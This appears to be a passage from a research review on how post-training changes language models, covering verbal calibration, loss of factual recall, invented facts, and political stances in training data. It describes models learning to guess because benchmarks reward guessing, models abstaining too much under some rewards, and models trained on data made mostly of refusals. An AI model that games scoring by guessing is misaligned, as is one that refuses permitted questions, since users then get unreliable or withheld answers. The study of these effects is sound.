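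The instruction also improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.51, barely above chance, to 0.70. These models can therefore convey more of their uncertainty than they normally do, so part of the problem is their default style. Further post-training can also help. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hedged answers, which improved both its calibration and its ranking.

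A hedge gives readers some information about a model's confidence, but the choice between hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" adds little. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They averaged each model's internal confidence in the sentences containing each uncertainty marker and found that the averages for different markers were close together. For Qwen3 32B, the markers ranked similarly by confidence across datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but this fell to 0.27 when they left out sentences with no hedge.

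The accuracy behind a marker also changes with the subject. Liu and colleagues used each marker's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on others. Across seven post-trained models, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on similar questions and 0.18 on a different dataset. A user who learns how often a model is right when it says "fairly certain" in one field can't assume the same rate in another.

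These three studies don't compare assistants with their base models, so they can't show whether post-training caused the problems. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 models, both base and post-trained, from five families in seven languages, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Post-training worsened the calibration of confidence measured from answer probabilities and repeated samples, as it did in the matched pairs of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. But it improved the calibration of confidence that the models expressed in words or percentages.

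This is compatible with the shift towards confident markers, because Zhou and colleagues counted how often models used each kind of marker, while Terranova and colleagues measured how well the wording matched accuracy. A base model can hedge often without hedging more on the answers it gets wrong. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement to post-trained models better following the instruction to state their confidence, so it may not carry over to conversations where nobody asks them to state it.

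In a smaller test on base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that even the direction of a marker's effect isn't reliable. It inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements and measured how the models' probabilities changed. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence, as expected, but "certainly" also reduced it in two post-trained versions.

In the seven-language study, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French wasn't statistically significant. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the weakest expressions of confidence than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers assigned lower ones to the strongest. A literal translation of a hedge may therefore convey a different level of confidence than the original.

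Models also have to describe probabilities that come from elsewhere, such as a flood forecast or a cancer risk. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and asked them to choose one of seven words for the likelihood of the event and one of seven for the certainty of the estimate. They scored whether stronger words went with higher values, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty, where no model exceeded 0.40.

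Most models chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however much the estimates varied. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so their difficulty was choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic. The low scores depend partly on the measure. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined certainty by the variance of the estimates. Their main score also penalises a model for leaving some of the seven words unused, and they acknowledge that avoiding "completely certain" in a message about cancer may be appropriate. They didn't compare matched models before and after post-training, so the preference for middling words could come from post-training or from the way people write about risk.

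## Factual accuracy and invented facts

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it can't retrieve a fact it did learn, or because it guesses instead of saying it doesn't know. An accuracy score can't distinguish these causes. Post-trained models usually score higher than their base versions on MMLU, for example, but the test is multiple-choice and gives no credit for declining to answer, so it reveals little about guessing or about recall when no options are given.

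### What stays the same inside the model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using causal tracing, which locates the hidden states that carry a fact. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it answer "true" or "false". They then replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with the state from a matching true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If this pushed the answer towards "true", the new state carried some of the relevant information. Repeating the swap for every token and layer mapped where each model holds such facts.

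The maps of the base and post-trained Llama correlated at 0.98 or more on seven sets of statements. The method probably raises this figure, because Du and colleagues set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero, and maps that are mostly zeros agree in most places. At individual positions, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also copied hidden states between the models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed, because post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

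The base models' internal representation of true and false also carried over to the post-trained models. Subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones gives a "truthfulness direction". A probe built from the base Llama's direction, applied to the post-trained model's hidden states, classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy. A probe built from the post-trained model's own direction reached 94.7%. On five other sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

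Refusal changed much more. When Du and colleagues added the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction to its hidden states, it refused every harmless request they tried, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The base direction still caused refusals on 85% of harmless requests in another version of the same base model that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the size of the change depends on the post-training method.

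*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* similarly found that post-training left the components that retrieve an answer almost unchanged but strengthened those that carry a user's opinion. Both studies support the view that post-training changes a model's behavior more than its knowledge. But statements about which country a city is in are easy, and a model could keep such facts while losing obscure ones.

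### Facts that became harder to recall

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested harder facts, such as the area of a lake in square kilometres. They gave four matched pairs of base and post-trained models unfinished sentences like "The area of X is" for 100 places. They sampled 8 to 12 continuations per wording, took the most common number as the model's answer, and counted it as right if it was within 5% of the true value. They also tested the post-trained models in their normal chat format.

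| Pair | Right, base | Right, post-trained, same prompt | Right, post-trained, chat | Right answer in at least one sample, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 90% → 87% |

The post-trained Gemma 3 models did just as badly with the base model's prompt, so the chat format didn't cause the loss. Post-training doesn't always cause a loss this large, since Gemma 2 27B lost only 8 points. Gemma 3 27B lost about 30 points here but gained slightly on MMLU after post-training, which shows that a large loss can fail to show up on a multiple-choice test.

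Khalil and Mourad conclude that the post-trained Gemma 3 27B forgot facts. The last column is weak evidence for this, because post-training also concentrates probability on fewer answers. A dozen samples then contain fewer different numbers, so the right one is less likely to appear even if the model could still produce it. The drop in how often the most common answer is correct is stronger evidence. Concentrating probability would not by itself change which answer is most probable, so something else must have changed the order. But the facts may still be in the weights, and a different prompt could retrieve them.

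The loss was concentrated in obscure facts. In the contest Khalil and Mourad built their system for, the base Gemma 3 27B scored 0.82 out of 1 on areas, and the post-trained version scored 0.62. They scored 0.96 and 0.95 on which countries share a border. This is compatible with the tracing results, which cover the easier kind of fact.

### Errors that post-training inherits

Some errors are already present in the base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish false claims that are common in the training text from facts that are too rare to learn. They credit early post-training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, with reducing errors of the first kind, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Human graders can often recognise a popular myth, but few would notice an error in a rare fact such as someone's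 birthday.

For rare facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model has to make errors even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. No pattern links a stranger to a birthday, so the classifier does badly on birthdays missing from the training text. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V|/|E| small. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

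A model that replaces its guesses with "I don't know" no longer matches the probabilities of its training text, so δ rises and the bound allows fewer errors. In the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a model that doesn't invent facts to be poorly calibrated in this sense. Fixing a base model's errors can thus make it less calibrated, but overconfidence in the answers it does give is still a fault.

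### New facts in the example replies

SFT can make a model less accurate on facts that the base model got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked models thousands of questions based on Wikipedia, such as what the capital of a state is, with several prompts. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on known facts left out of the training.

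Qwen 2.5 1.5B first learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, this accuracy fell to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues trained it only on known facts, accuracy did not fall and ended at 96%, so the harm came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The damage to what a model already knew grew quickly when the invented facts were about name-like entities such as "Bergadena", a fictional city, but stayed near zero when they were about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", even with a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference, in which a new fact overwrites part of the representation of similar old ones, so that learning where Bergadena is can cause errors about Milan. A shortage of storage space can't explain the difference between names and codes. Neither can the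 common explanation that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, because then the kind of new fact shouldn't matter. However, the test covers only facts that the model used to know, so training on unknown facts might still encourage guessing about things it never knew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the facts more tightly in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. Training that made one of these four attributes entirely new to the model cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half for people it had already learned about, and also lowered accuracy on real questions from Wikipedia. A small number of new facts did much more harm when the training data contained no familiar facts of the same type. The models' attention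 to the person's name in the question also weakened. Adding a few already learned facts near the end of training largely restored that attention and reduced the errors.

Two other fixes limit what training can change. Kaplan and colleagues first updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts stayed at 93%. Their second method, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. With this method, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT, and its accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points.

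They also tested both repairs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Alpaca | Change from the highest accuracy in any run | Change from the starting point | Replies preferred by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2% |

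The relevant figure for comparing base and post-trained models is the change from the starting point, which is small for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Learning the format makes known facts easier to produce, which hides much of the damage. Measuring only at the start and end of training would show a loss of 2.6 points, but not the better result that the same data could have given.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

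Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent facts after post-training because of how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring.

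Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the hard questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher despite its much higher error rate. When the researchers told both models how they would be scored, GPT-5-thinking-mini became the more accurate one, which suggests that its lower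 score had come partly from answering less often.

Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but they also answered fewer questions correctly, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the change.

This argument about incentives doesn't show that any developer's training followed them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested such scoring during training. They trained the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B further with GRPO, which compares replies to the same question. One run used a two-way reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other used a three-way reward that gave abstentions 0. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

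| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-way reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the model was no more reliable when it answered. It got more questions right because it stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. With the three-way reward, the model gave about one fewer right answer per hundred questions and more than 30 fewer wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. It abstained on more than two thirds of the questions.

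### Training a model to abstain

The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. GRPO makes a response more likely when it scores above its group's average. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If a model is wrong more often than right, this happens on most questions at the start of training. *KARL* (2026) reports that this can lead a model into an "abstention trap", in which it learns to abstain before it has tried enough answers to find the right ones.

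*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its theory of this kind of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Once a model abstains in every reply to a question, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. The collapse isn't inevitable. *KARL* shows it happening to Llama 3.1 8B on the NQ question set, but on the same set Wei and colleagues' Llama kept its accuracy and abstained on only about a quarter of the questions.

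*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reply 1 point if it is right or openly uncertain and 0 if it is wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by never answering, but the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's recall questions and 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a hard science test. Most of these were questions it would otherwise have got wrong. According to the paper, the model did not abstain on everything because training began from a model that could already express doubt, and keeping the confident right answers was the smallest change that earned a high reward.

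A more selective method uses the model's other attempts to decide when abstention is justified. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 replies to each question, rewarding "I don't know" only if none of the 16 was right and penalising it if any was. It also rewarded the model for judging correctly, before its final answer, whether its reasoning was reliable. The share of wrong answers that the model judged reliable was 58% to 72% lower than for base models, and the model still answered 86% to 91% of questions. The tests covered mathematics and common sense, where a second attempt often succeeds. If a question asked for an obscure date, one lucky guess among the 16 would cause the method to penalise "I don't know" even though the model didn't know the answer.

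### False statements behind a right answer

Reinforcement learning can also teach false facts even when every rewarded answer is correct. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and usually only the final answer determines the reward. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers Mount Everest but writes in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. Because the answer is correct, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO makes the whole reply more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

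Researchers trained six models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles, they took base models through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to identify false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in that reasoning contained false statements.

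Atmakuru and Goyal then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives. They gave these questions to copies of the model saved at different points in training and calculated

memorisation = average recall after the update − recall just before it,

where recall is the share of questions on which the model picks its own false statement. For comparison, they collected false statements from the same models' reasoning about questions that they never used for training.

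| False statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rewarded replies | +5.66 points | +4.01 points | +4.83 points |
| From questions outside the training | +0.47 | −0.13 | +0.17 |

All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions. Accuracy on new questions also rose over two passes through the training data, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see an improvement.

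Reasoning models often propose an idea, notice that it is wrong and go back, which is useful in mathematics. On TriviaQA, however, the models learned false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they hadn't, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. GRPO doesn't distinguish between a claim and its correction when both appear in a reply that earned a reward.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If a share p of the replies is right, each right reply gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). This weight is about 2.6 when one reply in eight is right and about 0.4 when seven are. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces lucky right answers to hard questions, along with any invented facts in the same replies.

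The basic test required a model to choose an answer, so it may have preferred its own false statement only for that reason. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore replaced one alternative with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. After training had rewarded the false statement, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The largest decline was 17.6 points, for one model on one dataset, and the others were between 4 and 10. There was no consistent change for false statements from questions outside the training.

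The learned errors lasted through a second pass over the data. The usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced memorisation on QuALITY by only 0.52 points. Its coefficient was 0.001, which is common but weak, so a stronger penalty might reduce memorisation more.

These results show that training on a question makes a model more likely to accept the false statements in its own rewarded reasoning. They don't show how often it will make those statements to a user unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading them that way. The probability the models assigned to the false statements, a measure closer to ordinary writing, also rose sharply after the update. The comparison with outside questions is less informative about the cause, because those questions differ in two ways: the model wasn't rewarded on them and didn't train on them.

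### Do reasoning models invent more?

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether training for reasoning makes models less factual. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that this training greatly increases false answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, report that the effect depends on how the model is trained, and that models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning become more accurate. Both studies tested DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model, R1.

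| Test | Task | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Answer questions built on common misconceptions | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval (Li and Ng) | Pick the factual answer out of two | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Answer misleading and factual questions in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall a fact | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall a hard fact | 23.8% | 28.5% |

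R1 was better at recalling facts and worse at rejecting false claims, so the two studies partly measured different abilities. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty steps in its reasoning.

Another problem with HaluEval is that its scores don't depend only on knowledge. Random guessing would score 50%, but the smaller reasoning models in the study scored between 12% and 34%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain scores so far below chance, so these models must have favoured the wrong option or often failed to give a usable answer.

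In both studies, models that learned to reason only by imitating R1's written solutions did worse. These models make up much of Li and Ng's evidence, although Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning caused the increase in false answers. One exception in their table is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that scored higher than GPT-4o on all three of their factual tests.

Yao and colleagues' evidence for combining SFT with reinforcement learning is also weak. It consists of four comparisons, all showing small gains. Only one is between a reasoning model and a base model, with TriviaQA accuracy rising from 68.1% to 70.8% for the Chinese model GLM-4-Z1-32B. For Qwen3 32B, they compared the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of reasoning rather than training.

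Yao and colleagues have stronger evidence that reinforcement learning without prior SFT does harm. TriviaQA accuracy fell in all three models trained this way, most of all in MiMo 7B, from 45.4% to 15.5%. Lost knowledge is one possible reason, but the models also often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Their hidden states contained less information about which answers were doubtful after this training, whereas training with both SFT and reinforcement learning increased that information. This adds to the evidence that some training recipes destroy information about uncertainty rather than merely rescale it.

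Li and Ng also tested a remedy that rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. A program compares each sentence of the reasoning with a passage from Wikipedia. Training then makes a sentence less likely if the passage contradicts it, even if the reply succeeded, and more likely if the passage supports it, even if the reply failed. This method raised the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. Training with ordinary GRPO on the same data produced a lower HaluEval score.

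This kind of reward acts directly on the mechanism that Atmakuru and Goyal describe, but it needs a reliable passage for every question. They also warn that penalising every false statement could discourage a model from trying out ideas and discarding them, which reasoning partly depends on. Li and Ng's Qwen also improved in mathematics, from 65.2% to 89.5% on school-level problems, but most of its training questions were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty on false statements limited its improvement.

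## Training data and controlled training runs

Comparing a matched pair of models can show that post-training changed a model's political answers, but not which part of the training changed them. To find the cause, some researchers count the political content in a model's training data. This covers data used in practice, but it can only suggest causes. Others train models on deliberately varied data, which can establish causes, but so far they have done this only with fairly small models.

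### Political content in the training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examines the non-overlapping training data of Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. The researchers drew random samples of English documents, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, using "neutral" for both centrist and non-political text.

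| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
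| Dolci Instruct DPO | Preference optimization, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The pretraining sets contain about two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. With the post-training sets included, the ratio is about three to one. Post-training data contains less than half as much political text, but that text is much more one-sided. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, 86% of the documents with a political lean are left-leaning.

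On a test set of news articles, the two labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they often labelled the rest neutral. This error would make the true imbalance larger than the table shows. The effect of false positives is harder to assess because neutral articles made up only 39% of the test set, compared with about 95% of the pretraining documents. If the models mislabelled just 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, those mistakes would account for a quarter of its left-leaning total. The researchers also sorted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without using labelling models. Left-leaning outlets supplied more of the articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, which supports the direction of the result.

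Next, the researchers compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O), and calculated

(S − O) / (S + O).

Each model's matching score is based on its answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement was presented in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, with 30 answers sampled for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

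The Olmo 3 base model took the same side as its post-trained versions, but more weakly, and its stance on two of the eight issues wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of Dolmino 3. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the correlation between the model and its SFT data was 0.96. The researchers conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between data and model.

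The rise in correlation could be due to chance, because with only eight issues the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.59 to 0.98 and 0.80 to 0.99). Correlation also ignores how strong the stances are. If post-training doubled the strength of every stance, the model would become much more partisan but the correlation wouldn't change. And the four pretraining sets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably match text it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data. The researchers describe the link as an association, not a cause.

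### How a left-leaning corpus can give a centrist score

These counts seem to conflict with the questionnaires, on which most base models scored near the centre. Both results can be right, because noise in the questionnaire scores can easily hide a weak political lean.

Take an invented model. Suppose that 64% of the partisan documents in its corpus lean left, as in Dolma 3, and that one in three of its survey answers reflects this share. The other two are coin tosses, because a base model often doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. The model then gives the left-wing answer about 55% of the time:

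0.64 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.55.

A researcher asks each question ten times and records the most common answer. If X is the number of left-wing answers in ten, and ties count as half, the chance of recording a left-wing answer is

P(X > 5) + ½ P(X = 5) ≈ 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62.

A model with that lean would give about 29 left-wing answers on a 46-question survey. A model with no lean would give 23 on average, but often three or four more or fewer, so the survey could barely distinguish the two models. Averaging 2,160 answers per statement would easily reveal the lean.

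The same arithmetic exaggerates later changes. If post-training raised the model's tendency from 55% to 65%, the researcher would record left-wing answers on about 83% of the questions, so a 10-point shift in the model would look like a 21-point shift on the survey.

Random answers can't explain every centrist score. The base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept usually gave the same answer when the options changed places, whereas a model answering at random would do so only about half the time. Fixed answering habits, such as a preference for the word "Support", are a likelier explanation for those models' scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme habit of this kind in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* Their three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the研究 team did not score them. Such a habit can produce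 a centrist score whatever the training text contained.

A centrist score is therefore weak evidence that a base model has no lean. Some of the shift in matched pairs may be an existing lean that shows up once the model learns to answer questions. But Olmo 3's post-training data is more one-sided than its pretraining data, so the shift could equally come from that data. Separating the two explanations requires training experiments.

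### Stances learned from ordinary example replies

Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat and Alpaca on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 50 questions on each of 11 topics. They saved copies of each model throughout training, sampled five replies per question from every copy, and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models changed early in training. On immigration, the small Llama nearly reached its highest share of neutral replies after 9% of its training on WildChat. Each model's final stance depended on the training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples on the same subjects as their questions. In WildChat, 72.3% of these were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive.

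Nobody designed either dataset to teach political views. WildChat's replies came from an OpenAI chatbot and reflect its habits. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. A model trained on WildChat may therefore look even-handed in a stance count when it has mostly learned to refuse.

Alpaca's influence isn't straightforwardly political either. In this study, "support" means support for the topic itself, which is usually the left-wing position on immigration but the right-wing one on the death penalty. Most of the 11 topics are progressive causes, such as climate action, labour rights and gender equality, so a model that has simply learned to be agreeable will look left-wing.

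### Preference pairs that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization to these models, using two public datasets of chosen and rejected replies. They report that it changed stances very little, and suggest this is because the two replies in a pair usually take the same position and differ mainly in length, tone and style.

For this test, a Qwen model wrote one supportive and one opposed reply to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive reply was always the chosen one in one run, and the opposed reply was in another. The test compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and largely stops updating the model once the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin. The table gives the changes for climate action in percentage points. The figures for public pairs come from one of the two public datasets, and the other two columns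 are for the small Llama trained on WildChat.

| Method | Public pairs: change in support | Supportive reply chosen: change in support | Opposed reply chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +20 | +5 | +4 |
| DPO | +1 | +44 | +57 |
| SimPO | +27 | +24 | +2 |

The results for DPO fit the explanation fairly well. With the public pairs, support for climate action barely moved and opposition rose by 10 points. With pairs built to disagree, the chosen stance gained 44 or 57 points. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 90 points, although Bhatia and colleagues say it moves a model only partway when the chosen stance conflicts with the stance the model learned in SFT.

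PPO and SimPO are exceptions, because both raised support for climate action at least as much with the public pairs as with pairs built to disagree. A change of 20 or 27 points is in the same range as the 15 and 38 points by which SFT had changed stances on immigration. With the public pairs, all three methods also reduced the share of neutral replies by 5 to 24 points on the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures. Preference optimization on everyday data can thus make a model less neutral even if nobody chose the data for its politics.

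The differences between methods are less reliable than they appear. DPO used a learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) twenty times that of the other two methods, and this could explain much of its larger effect. PPO's apparently small effect also depended on the starting model. In another model from the same study, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 42 points.

These experiments also make the DPO figure in the Olmo 3 audit, a ratio of 4.46 to 1, harder to interpret. Training on this data could teach the model a great deal about politics if only the chosen replies lean left, but it teaches little if the rejected replies do too.

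### Mixing two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. Liu and colleagues varied only whose opinions the training data contained. They started from the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected and kept those on which two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

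They reworded half of the questions 25 times each for training and set the other half aside. In each dataset, a proportion p of the answers came from the first group and the rest from the second, with p rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths. Every path began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. They varied p only in the last stage of each path and used an even split in earlier stages.

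If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the trained model gives the first and the second group's answer, its agreement with the first group is

A(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Amplification measures how far the model goes beyond its data:

A(p) − p if p is above 0.5, and p − A(p) if p is below 0.5.

When SFT used 60% Democratic and 40% Republican answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72. If each of the 100 questions matched one party or the other, 72 answers would be Democratic and 28 Republican. The model was therefore 12 points more Democratic than its data, an amplification of 0.12 (0.72 − 0.60). With 40% Democratic answers, agreement with Democrats was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction.

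Part of this effect comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, so that answer would be counted every time and the agreement would be 1. Liu and colleagues also calculated a score from the full probabilities. With that score, amplification was smaller on all five paths, especially for SFT alone, but it didn't disappear.

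The next table shows amplification on the training questions, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The last column comes from another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues tried to remove a model's existing preference.

| Path | Average amplification | Preferences out of 11 that no mixture could remove (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | 0, 0, 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | at most 2 in each |
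| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | at most 2 in each |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 3, 7, 0 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 4, 5, 8 |

Training sequences that ended with GRPO amplified least, and the one that used DPO before GRPO had the lowest figure. This is probably because the model learned less in the last stage, not because it reproduced the training mixture more faithfully. After DPO, the model gave its top answer such a high probability that most of the eight replies GRPO compares would have been identical, leaving little to learn from.

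The result also depended on whether the models reasoned in writing before answering. When they did, their agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture, with little or no amplification.

On the questions that Liu and colleagues had held out of training, the models also moved towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. The shift was usually smaller than the imbalance in the data, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

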